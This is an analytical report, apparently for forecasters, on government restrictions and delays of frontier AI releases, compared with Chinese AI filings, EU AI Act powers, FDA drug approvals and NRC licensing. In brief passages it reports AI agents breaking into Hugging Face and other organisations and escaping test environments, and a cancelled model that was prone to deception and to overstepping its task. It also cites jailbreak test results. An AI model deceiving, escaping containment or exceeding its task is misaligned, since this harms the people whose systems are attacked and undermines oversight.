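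GPT-6 Astra is the only release since August with a documented delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that over several weeks the company put off parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It did so partly because its agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. After that incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. The announcement does not mention a government review, so on present evidence the delay was OpenAI's own decision.

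Officials asked for a restricted launch of GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI had rated its cyber risk below "Critical". Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. In expert tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Yet OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing the rating, at first only to businesses, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Most paying ChatGPT users were due to get access within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

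One explanation is that OpenAI had already imposed the limits that officials would have asked for. It initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials may also have reviewed the model quietly under the new framework. This is plausible because the partner emails continued into September and Astra's first users were also a limited set of organisations. If they did, the length of the review can't be inferred from the two days between announcement and release.

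### How far the gaps could move the counts

The government restricted at least two of the eight releases, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both before the framework existed. It is not confirmed to have restricted or delayed any of the five releases that definitely came later. Gemini 4 cannot be placed in either group without a release date.

The true number of government restrictions or delays could be anywhere from two to eight, because the government's role in the other six releases is not established. The top of that range is unlikely, because suspensions are hard to hide when customers lose access immediately, and the press quickly reported the request to limit GPT-5.6.

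A delay before launch is much easier to miss, because a developer can include the government's 30 days of early access in its schedule. Suppose OpenAI had finished GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-October and given officials access for a month before releasing it. The review would have kept the model off the market for that month, but OpenAI would still have released it on schedule, and the public would have seen it announced and released on the same day.

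A little new information could therefore change the record considerably. If officials caused even part of Astra's delay, the count would rise from two of eight to three of eight, and from none to one among the five releases since August. Counting Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as separate releases would matter less, because three restrictions in 11 is nearly the same share as two in eight.

The table lists only released models, so it cannot show a lasting refusal. If the government had privately blocked one other flagship model, the rate of lasting refusals would be one in nine, but the table would be the same.

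### Models that developers held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its task to complete it (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so these faults affected its main selling point. The public explanation rests on press reports of Jain's account.

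The cancellation was not a government refusal. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" and argues that such a decision should not be left to a private company.

It is also doubtful that the US framework would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework tests hacking ability, whereas this model's reported faults were deception and a tendency to exceed its instructions. Forecasters therefore have reason to be wary of counting the cancellation as a refusal that the government would otherwise have made.

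OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the news of the cancellation. Depending on how similar the two models are, GPT-6.1 Astra was either never released or released late under a new number. OpenAI also held back at least one other model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company deactivated an unnamed, unreleased system that had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic's decision in November was broader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause applies to general release, so it appears to allow access by selected organisations, as with the Mythos models. Amodei announced the separate six-week training delay at the same time and said no incident had prompted it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each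 new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

Anthropic can end the pause without anyone's permission, and outsiders can learn little from it about what officials would accept. The pause does affect which models officials see. Anthropic made three of the eight releases in the table, so a long pause would noticeably reduce the number of cases. The effect on the refusal rate is harder to predict. OpenAI's cancellation kept a badly behaved model away from reviewers, which should make refusals rarer. Anthropic's pause temporarily removes a developer that is being cautious, so the models still submitted may have weaker safeguards on average. The government objected in June to a gap in Anthropic's filters, and the company's next public model should have better ones.

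## China's registration rule and Europe's powers to restrict a model

Chinese law requires developers to wait for officials before release, whereas American developers have done so by agreement or under pressure. Seven agencies jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that Article 17 requires a security assessment and an official filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

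The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can use an unfiled model internally or sell access to it abroad, so a refusal keeps the service from domestic users but does not necessarily prevent other uses of the model.

### What a developer files, and who decides

A public chatbot in China needs two filings. The developer files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and the generative AI service itself with the CAC's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The algorithm filing is due within ten working days after the service starts, so it need not delay a launch. The service filing must come before the launch, so it can hold up a release.

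For that second filing, the developer submits an application form, a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024 and later turned them into a national standard. The developer must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy and trade secrets. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

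Two smaller sets of at least 500 questions each test what the model declines to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first set. The second set contains legitimate questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a developer can fail by making its chatbot too cautious.

Because the pass marks are public, a developer can run the tests itself and wait to apply until its model passes, which should keep formal refusals low. The tests also mostly cover what a model says, whereas American officials intervened in June over what models could do to computer systems. Even a complete record of Chinese decisions would therefore be weak evidence of how often a government will object to a model's hacking ability.

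The provincial office passes the application to the national regulator for a final decision, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. When Mercedes-Benz filed a voice assistant for its cars, the city of Beijing recommended it and several national authorities then reviewed it, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). An application can therefore fail at either the provincial or the national stage, and if a provincial official declines to forward it, the national record may not show the refusal.

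Developers whose apps call a model that somebody else has already filed only have to register with the local office. Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* advises foreign companies that they can often enter the market this way. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so Chinese regulators never decide on the best-known foreign models.

### 1,245 approved services and no published refusals

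By 31 October 2026, developers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table combines these figures with earlier official totals reported in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

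| Date | Services filed, total | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

The total has grown more than nineteenfold in under three years, and the pace is still rising, with 133 services added in September and October alone. These figures would be unlikely if the CAC were turning most applicants away, but they don't include a refusal rate. The CAC's notices list only completed filings, and leave out how many developers applied, failed at the first attempt or gave up, and how long anyone waited.

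The best official figure on waiting times comes from Beijing, which has more filed models than any other city. In February 2026, city officials said they had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The average presumably leaves out companies that are still waiting or have dropped out. Guidance before filing may also have moved some of the work to a period the average doesn't count.

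There is even less evidence on failed first attempts. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what might be wrong, adjusted the model and passed on the second try, after a process that took months. This case shows that a model can pass after first being refused, but not how often first refusals happen.

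Apple's experience suggests that the regulator can also leave an application pending. The company launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the United States in October 2024. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was delaying applications from Apple and its Chinese partner Alibaba because of the trade dispute with Washington. Approval came in July 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026). *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that Chinese developers got access in November and that Apple planned to open the service to the public in December.

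The review did not cause all of that two-year gap, since Apple also had to find local partners and adapt the service to their models. But if the Financial Times was right, the regulator had the application for at least 13 months, several times the Beijing average. The official record will list it like any other completed filing.

Most visible punishment falls on products that break the rules after launch. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the two official lists. "Dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to removal, so the figure is not a count of suspensions. App stores also do some of the enforcement. 解 and 赵 report that in July 2023, two weeks before the Measures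 took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT and told their developers that they lacked the necessary licences.

### Two freezes on video-game licences

The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, so a regulator could hold up approvals for as long as it likes. China has already halted approvals for video games, which need a government licence before they can go on sale there. Twice in recent years, the authorities stopped issuing licences to anyone.

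The first freeze began at the end of March 2018, when a government reorganisation moved control of games to the Communist Party's propaganda department. Officials were also worried about addiction and short-sightedness in children. Licensing resumed in late December, about nine months later. The second freeze lasted almost nine months, from late July 2021 to 11 April 2022. The government limited minors to about three hours of online games a week during this freeze.

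The authorities did not announce either freeze at the start or say when it would end. When they resumed licensing in April 2022, the first list of 45 games included none from Tencent or NetEase, the two largest publishers, which had to wait until September. The authorities approved no foreign games until December 2022, 18 months after the previous batch of imports. The number of licences fell from about 1,400 in 2020 to 512 in 2022, then recovered to more than 1,000 in 2023.

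A refusal rate would miss all this because it doesn't count applications left undecided. For some studios, the delay was as bad as a refusal. The state-run Securities Daily counted about 14,000 games-related companies that closed in the second half of 2021, although many small studios would have failed anyway.

The two freezes on game approvals lasted about 18 of the 96 months from 2018 to 2025. A publisher that finished a game at a random moment in those years had nearly a one in five chance of finding approvals frozen, however good its application. At the September and October 2026 pace of AI filings, a similar freeze would hold back nearly 600 services.

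Such a freeze looks less likely for AI than it was for games. Chinese leaders treat AI as a strategic industry, and the CAC has been approving services faster each year. But the game freezes had little to do with any particular game, and a reorganisation or a public scandal could interrupt AI filings in the same way. This is a reason to estimate the chance of a general stop separately from the chance that a regulator objects to a given model. American officials have not stopped all releases at once, but the "informal" licensing that critics complained about in June would make it easy for them to do so without an announcement.

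### What the European Commission can do to a model

Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the developer of a general-purpose model needs no approval before launch. If it trained the model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

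These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents. If the documents are not enough, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, and the developer must provide access. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the law, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

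In the terms used for the American cases, Europe can suspend a model but cannot refuse one. It would probably act more slowly than Washington did in June, when it gave Anthropic 90 minutes' warning. The Act lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding measures, and the developer can end the matter by offering commitments that the Commission accepts.

So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers. In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*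 (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The two companies released four flagship models between 2 August and early December, and the Commission is not known to have restricted any of them.

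If the investigations open, they will face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers had already questioned that reading in October. The outcome will help settle whether Europe can act on what a model does before its release. If the exemption holds, the Commission may have to wait until a dangerous model is on the market before it can do much. Even if the Commission wins, a ban on the model would be surprising, because the obvious remedy for a poorly contained test is better containment.

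### Late launches in Europe

European users have often received AI products months after Americans, and companies tend to blame regulation. The best-documented delays all predate the Commission's new powers and arose under privacy and competition laws. Regulators caused more of the delay in some cases than in others.

Google opened its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, to users in about 180 countries on 10 May 2023 but left out the European Union. In mid-June it was about to launch there when Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google under EU privacy law, said the company had not supplied an assessment of the risks to personal data. Google postponed the launch, made changes and released Bard in the EU on 13 July. EU users waited 64 days longer than other users. Google had chosen to stay out of the EU until mid-June, and the regulator's objection accounts for about the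 last 30 days of the delay.

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, is a less clear case. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta agreed, and announced that it would not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being, because without local data the product would be "second-rate". It launched there nine months later, in March 2025, with a version it said was not trained on European users' data, which suggests that it could have released a similar product sooner. The regulator's objection to the training contributed to the delay, but much of the delay was a commercial decision.

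In June 2024, before any regulator had objected, Apple said it would keep Apple Intelligence off European iPhones that year because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. European iPhone users got the features at the end of March 2025, five months after Americans. Apple may have been unsure what the law required, but it also had a dispute with the Commission over that law and an interest in showing Europeans what they might lose because of it. The delay should not count towards a rate of government delays, though a forecaster who only wants to know when Europeans will get a product should include it.

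A European authority has forced a leading chatbot offline at least once. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The later suspension of Fable 5 followed much the same course.

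### British testing without a veto

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models before release, but no law lets it block a release or requires developers to give it access. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had tested more than 30 models and had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it attacked, although newer systems took much longer to break. If Britain had required models to be free of universal jailbreaks before release, none of those systems would have passed. Developers used the findings to strengthen their safeguards and decided for themselves to release the models.

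## New medicines: the US Food and Drug Administration

A company cannot sell a new prescription medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. American law does not require such approval for AI models, although some people have proposed an "FDA for AI". The FDA has decided thousands of applications and publishes a good deal about them, so its record is useful for estimating how often a strict reviewer refuses an application at first and approves it later.

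### From the first meeting to a decision

Companies usually talk to the FDA years before they apply. The agency's drug centre received more than 4,500 meeting requests in 2025, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). At one kind of meeting, the company and the reviewers discuss the design of the large trials whose results will later decide the application. A company can also send in a trial plan for formal assessment, which the FDA aims to complete within 45 days. Companies can therefore learn a lot about their chances before they apply.

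The company then submits its evidence on how well the drug works, how safe it is and how the company will make it. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and if it isn't, the agency refuses to file it. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* reports that the agency sent refuse-to-file letters for 73 of 1,180 new drug applications, or 6.2%, from 2008 to 2017. These early refusals are easy to leave out of an approval rate, but one can delay a drug's approval by a year and a half, according to Citeline's *FDA Refuse-To-File Decisions Are Rare*.

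Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews in exchange for the agency committing to target dates. For a novel drug, meaning one whose active ingredient is new to the US market, the target is ten months from filing, or six under priority review. Priority review is mainly for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Including the 60-day filing period, the targets are about twelve and eight months from the day the application arrives. The FDA aims to decide at least 90% of applications on time. A drug is not approved automatically if the agency misses the date.

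When a decision is contentious, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency does not have to follow the committee's advice.

At the end of the review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which explains why the agency cannot approve the application in its current form and what the company must fix. This first refusal may not be final, because the company can resubmit. The FDA then aims to decide within two or six months, depending on how much new material it has to review.

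### How often the first answer is no

*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin, Yasinskaya and colleagues, 2014) gives the most detailed count, compiled by FDA researchers who could read the agency's internal reviews. It covers 302 novel drugs whose makers first applied between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them, or half, in the first review cycle and another 71 by the end of June 2013, for a total of 222, or 73.5%. Those 71 drugs were approved a median of 435 days after the first refusal, with waits ranging from 47 days to six and a half years.

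The study left out generic drugs, biologics (medicines that come from living cells, such as antibodies), and seven applications that companies withdrew before the FDA acted. Counting those seven as failures would lower the first-cycle rate only to 49%. The eventual approval rate is probably a little too low, because a company refused in late 2012 had only months to fix the problem before the study ended.

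Of the 151 drugs that failed to win approval at first, companies resubmitted 87, and the FDA approved 71 of those (82%). The other 64 made up four-fifths of the 80 drugs still unapproved when the study ended. The FDA had refused each of them only once, and their makers had given up or were still working on a new application. A forecast of lasting refusals therefore depends partly on how willing applicants are to try again.

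Approval rates also varied widely by type of drug. The FDA approved 68% of priority drugs in the first cycle, compared with 40% of those under standard review. By medical specialty, the rate ranged from 72% for cancer drugs to 31% for drugs for lung disease and allergies. Sacks and colleagues attribute the higher rate for priority drugs to medical need, which meant that the drugs' benefits more often outweighed their risks.

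First-cycle approval has since become more common. The FDA's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, including some biologics, and 39 of those (85%) passed in the first cycle. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that an FDA official said this was higher than in recent years. The 85% is a share of approved drugs, whereas the earlier 50% was a share of all the drugs in the study. Of the drugs in that study that were eventually approved, 151 of 222 (68%) passed in the first cycle, so the increase is about 17 percentage points rather than 35.

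An approval rate for all first decisions in 2025 must also count the refusals. The drug centre sent 19 complete response letters for 18 novel drugs that year. If all 18 were refused for the first time, the FDA approved 39 of 57 drugs at the first attempt, or 68%. If some had been refused before, the approval rate was higher, so at most about a third of novel drugs were refused at the first attempt.

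The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives broader figures that include applications for new versions of existing drugs. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, which ended that September, the agency approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first review cycle. Over the previous nine years, the priority rate ranged from 69% to 89% and the standard rate from 50% to 67%. The 2024 figures are preliminary, and the FDA considers it too early to estimate a rate for applications filed in fiscal 2025.

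Better communication between the FDA and companies is one likely reason for the improvement. The 2012 renewal of the user-fee law introduced a review model for novel drugs, with extra meetings during the review. First-cycle approval rates then rose significantly, according to Citeline's *PDUFA V 'Program' First-Cycle Approval Rates Significantly Higher For All Applications*. Companies may also have learned to submit stronger applications.

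### On time by the FDA's own measure

The FDA usually meets its deadlines. For novel drugs and biologics filed in fiscal 2024, it decided 38 of 40 priority applications on time, and 27 of the 29 standard applications that had come due. Of the 69 applications filed in fiscal 2025, it had completed 22 by the end of September 2025, all on time. The agency lost an unusual number of staff that year and was falling short of two of its ten review goals, both for other kinds of application.

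The drug centre also met its target dates for 44 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in calendar year 2025, or 96%. IntuitionLabs, a software company, cites an industry analysis that found an on-time rate of 78% for the second half of that year. The figures may not conflict, because the FDA's 96% excludes drugs it refused or had not yet decided on.

These rates measure how quickly the FDA makes a decision, not how quickly a drug reaches patients. A refusal by the target date counts as on time. When the FDA approves a drug after several review cycles, its approval statistics count the drug as on time if the last cycle met its target date. A drug can therefore reach the market more than a year after its original target date and still count as on time. Any on-time rate the US government might publish for its reviews of AI models would have the same limitation if the clock restarted after each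 objection.

### What the FDA objects to

Drugs often fail their first review because the evidence is too weak to show whether they are safe and effective. Companies had not clearly established the right dose for 24 of the 151 drugs that failed the first review between 2000 and 2012. Another 20 had trials that measured the wrong thing, such as a change in a laboratory result that might not mean patients feel better or live longer. A further 20 beat a placebo but seemed less effective than existing treatments.

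The type of objection strongly affected a drug's later chances. The table uses the counts from Sacks and colleagues.

| Problems at the first review | Drugs that failed | Later approved |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Both efficacy and safety | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Only manufacturing or labelling | 23 | 19 (83%) |

A company can repair a factory or rewrite a label without changing the drug. It can sometimes deal with a safety problem by warning doctors or limiting who takes the medicine. It can usually do much less if the drug doesn't work well enough. Some safety problems were just as hard to overcome. In 11 of the failed applications, more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of those drugs during the study.

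Until recently, outsiders relied heavily on companies to learn why the FDA had refused a drug. In a 2015 analysis, FDA staff found that 85% of companies had left the agency's safety and efficacy concerns out of their announcements, RAPS reported. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. The agency cited quality or manufacturing problems in 150 of 202 letters (74%), according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025).

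The 74% figure overstates how often manufacturing is the obstacle. As RAPS noted, the July letters covered only drugs that the FDA later approved, so they left out the drugs whose problems were hardest to fix. In September 2025 the FDA added 89 letters for pending or withdrawn applications, which describe problems with safety and effectiveness. RSM, a consulting firm, has since reviewed about 300 letters and found that the reasons for refusal differed notably between products that were later approved and those that have not been.

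Manufacturing problems can also delay drugs whose effects are already well understood. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration’s Program* examined 260 applications for HIV medicines intended for poorer countries, many of them generics. The FDA sent at least one complete response letter for 95 of the applications (37%), and one application received six. The most common grounds were manufacturing and chemistry.

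Refusals in 2026 involved the same range of problems. The FDA turned down bitopertin, a drug for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful, because its maker had not shown that an improvement in a blood marker would help patients. The company held one of the agency's new vouchers for faster review, and Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency* describes bitopertin as the first novel drug to complete a review under that scheme. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'complete response letter'* reported that in April the agency refused GTx-104, a treatment for patients with a burst brain aneurysm, because of manufacturing and non-clinical deficiencies.

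The outcome can also depend on who makes the final decision. In January 2026 the FDA refused Ebvallo, a cell therapy from Atara Biotherapeutics. BioSpace's *Complete response letters* reports that a former agency employee called the decision a "complete reversal" of the reviewers' consensus and said the reviewers had seen manufacturing as the only barrier. If that account is right, even a good historical rate can be a poor predictor when an agency's leadership changes.

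### Forzinity: from refusal to approval

Forzinity (elamipretide) is the first approved treatment for Barth syndrome, a rare, life-threatening disease that weakens the heart and other muscles. Its developer, Stealth BioTherapeutics, went through almost every stage of the FDA's approval process.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Stealth submits its first application |
| October 2021 | The FDA refuses to file it |
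| January 2024 | Stealth applies again, and the FDA later accepts the application for priority review |
| 10 October 2024 | An advisory committee votes 10 to 6 that the drug is effective |
| 29 January 2025 | Original target date, which the FDA extends by three months |
| 29 April 2025 | The FDA misses the new target date |
| Late May 2025 | The FDA sends a complete response letter |
| August 2025 | Stealth resubmits |
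| 19 September 2025 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |

The dispute was about efficacy. Stealth's controlled trial had only 12 patients, and the drug failed to meet the main goals. The company argued that longer follow-up and a comparison with untreated patients showed a benefit. Most of the advisory committee agreed, but the FDA refused full approval.

In its letter, however, the agency suggested accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious condition onto the market based on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For Forzinity, that sign was stronger knee muscles. This approval was equivalent to a conditional clearance for an AI model. The company must confirm the benefit in a further study, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the company fails to do so. The approval also covers only patients who weigh at least 30 kilograms, which excludes many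 young children.

Stealth waited less than four months for approval counted from the complete response letter, but almost four years counted from the refusal to file. The FDA still lists the drug, Forzinity, among those it approved on time in 2025.

The FDA refused Lynozyfic, Regeneron's treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, in August 2024 because inspectors checking an outside plant for another company's product had found faults there. The plant was due to fill Lynozyfic's vials. The agency approved the drug on 2 July 2025, according to FDA's *CY 2025 CDER Drug and Biologic Calendar Year Priority Approvals*. The faults delayed approval by more than ten months, although they had nothing to do with how well the drug worked.

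Other companies reapply and are refused again. In July 2025 the FDA refused RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma. Replimune reported that the agency did not consider the trial adequate and well controlled. The Front Room, a website that tracks regulatory decisions, reported that the FDA refused the resubmitted application on 10 April 2026. PTC Therapeutics spent 12 years seeking approval for Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It withdrew its application after two refusals to file and one complete response letter. A count based only on final status would include Translarna as a withdrawal and omit the earlier refusals.

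### Whether deadlines make approvals less safe

The user-fee deadlines were a response to complaints that the FDA took too long. Critics have worried ever since that reviewers might approve a drug to meet a deadline when they would otherwise have asked more questions.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, also co-wrote the model of how firms decide whether to submit a product. The researchers compared approval times before and after the 1992 law and found that approvals had begun to cluster in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

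The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of other drugs of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Manufacturers were also more likely to discontinue at least one form of one of these drugs, such as a particular tablet.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for safety withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data were compatible with anything from a small increase in the odds to a very large one. The interval is this wide because few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons. Sacks and colleagues found that only one of the novel drugs approved during their 12-year study, the painkiller valdecoxib, was withdrawn for this reason. With so few cases, a handful of misclassified drugs could change the result.

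Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, of the FDA, made much the same criticism in a letter to the journal. They wrote that the study's data contained errors and that they found no statistically significant link using the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggested that deadlines cut short discussions late in a review in which reviewers and outside advisers might have explored a drug's risks further.

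Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. Reviewers might approve an easy case early but need until the deadline for a drug with worrying side effects, which would produce the same pattern even if the deadline had no effect on the quality of the review. But the comparison group includes some drugs approved after their deadlines, and many of those were presumably difficult cases too. The evidence gives some reason to suspect that deadlines reduce safety, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

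The bunching itself is much better established, and recent figures are consistent with it. The deadline for a novel drug under priority review is eight months. According to the FDA, the median priority application took 8.0 months from arrival to first approval in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2025, although the last three figures are estimates. All five figures include drugs that needed more than one review. Regulators with firm deadlines tend to use all the time they have, so if the US government set a deadline for its decisions on AI models, most clearances would probably come near the end of the period, even for models that raise few concerns.

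### The drugs that never reach the FDA

The FDA's approval rates describe a small and heavily selected group of drugs. Only about one in six drugs that enter human trials wins approval, according to a 2010 estimate that Sacks and colleagues cite. For most of the others, no one ever files an application.

If 100 drugs enter human trials and 17 win approval, an FDA approval rate of 73.5% implies that companies applied for about 23. They abandoned the other 77 during the trials, and only six failed after an application. More than nine in ten failures therefore happened before the FDA had an application to refuse. These numbers are only illustrative because they combine figures from two different studies.

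In later industry figures, even more of the failures came before the application. BIO, a trade association for biotechnology companies, analysed development programmes from 2011 to 2020 and estimated the overall chance of success at 7.9%. About half the programmes got through phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small group. Only 29% of those that reached phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, went on to phase 3. About 58% of the phase 3 programmes led to an application, and the FDA approved 91% of the applications. BIO counted each disease a drug was tested against as a separate programme and included some drugs that were not novel, so its 91% is not directly comparable with the 73.5% in the earlier study.

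The FDA did not cause all of these early failures. Many drugs do not work, and companies drop others because a competitor is ahead or the market looks too small. But the agency's requirements influence many decisions to drop a drug, because companies often stop development when trial results look too weak to submit, as in Carpenter and Ting's model. The FDA can also halt a trial it considers unsafe.

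The FDA's first-cycle rate is most relevant to an AI model that its developer has finished testing and wants to release, and much less relevant to one still in training. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra resembles a drug that failed in a late trial. AI developers do not yet have to meet a public standard of evidence like the FDA's, so they may bring weaker candidates to officials than drug companies do. But a developer can often retrain a model or add a filter in weeks, whereas a drug company with weak evidence of efficacy may need years for another trial.

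## Nuclear reactors: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Many proposed nuclear reactors fail during the government's review or after the company has its licence, whereas most medicines that fail do so before their makers apply for approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has formally refused very few proposed reactors, but companies have built only two of the 28 they applied for between 2007 and 2009.

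### Licences and the review

The NRC licenses reactors by two routes. On the older one, a company gets a construction permit, builds the plant, and then needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. On the newer one, it gets a combined licence, which covers both stages for a particular site and lasts 40 years. Companies can settle some matters beforehand by getting an early site permit or by choosing a reactor design that the NRC has already certified.

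NRC staff first check whether an application is complete enough to review on a predictable schedule. If it isn't, but the applicant can fill the gaps within about six months, staff usually hold the application. Otherwise they give the applicant a chance to withdraw, according to the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022). This practice helps keep denials rare.

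Once the staff accept an application, they review the reactor's safety and environmental effects. They send the company written requests for more information, audit its internal documents and hold public meetings. A company that doesn't answer a request within 30 days, or another period set by the staff, risks denial. Opponents of the plant can ask for a hearing, and a licensing board of administrative judges decides the issues they raise. For the recent construction permits, the NRC also held a hearing after the staff had finished their review, and the commissioners then voted.

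### Granted, withdrawn, suspended and denied

Figures for the first generation of plants cover approvals much better than refusals. From 1954 to 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, according to President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). That number leaves out reactors that companies abandoned after getting a permit and applications that they withdrew, so it can't be used to calculate an approval rate.

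The record since 2007 is more complete. The table shows the outcomes of the 18 combined licence applications that companies filed from 2007 to 2009, according to the NRC's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors*.

| Outcome | Applications | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Licence issued | 8 | 14 |
| Withdrawn | 8 | 10 |
| Suspended | 2 | 4 |
| Denied | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 28 |

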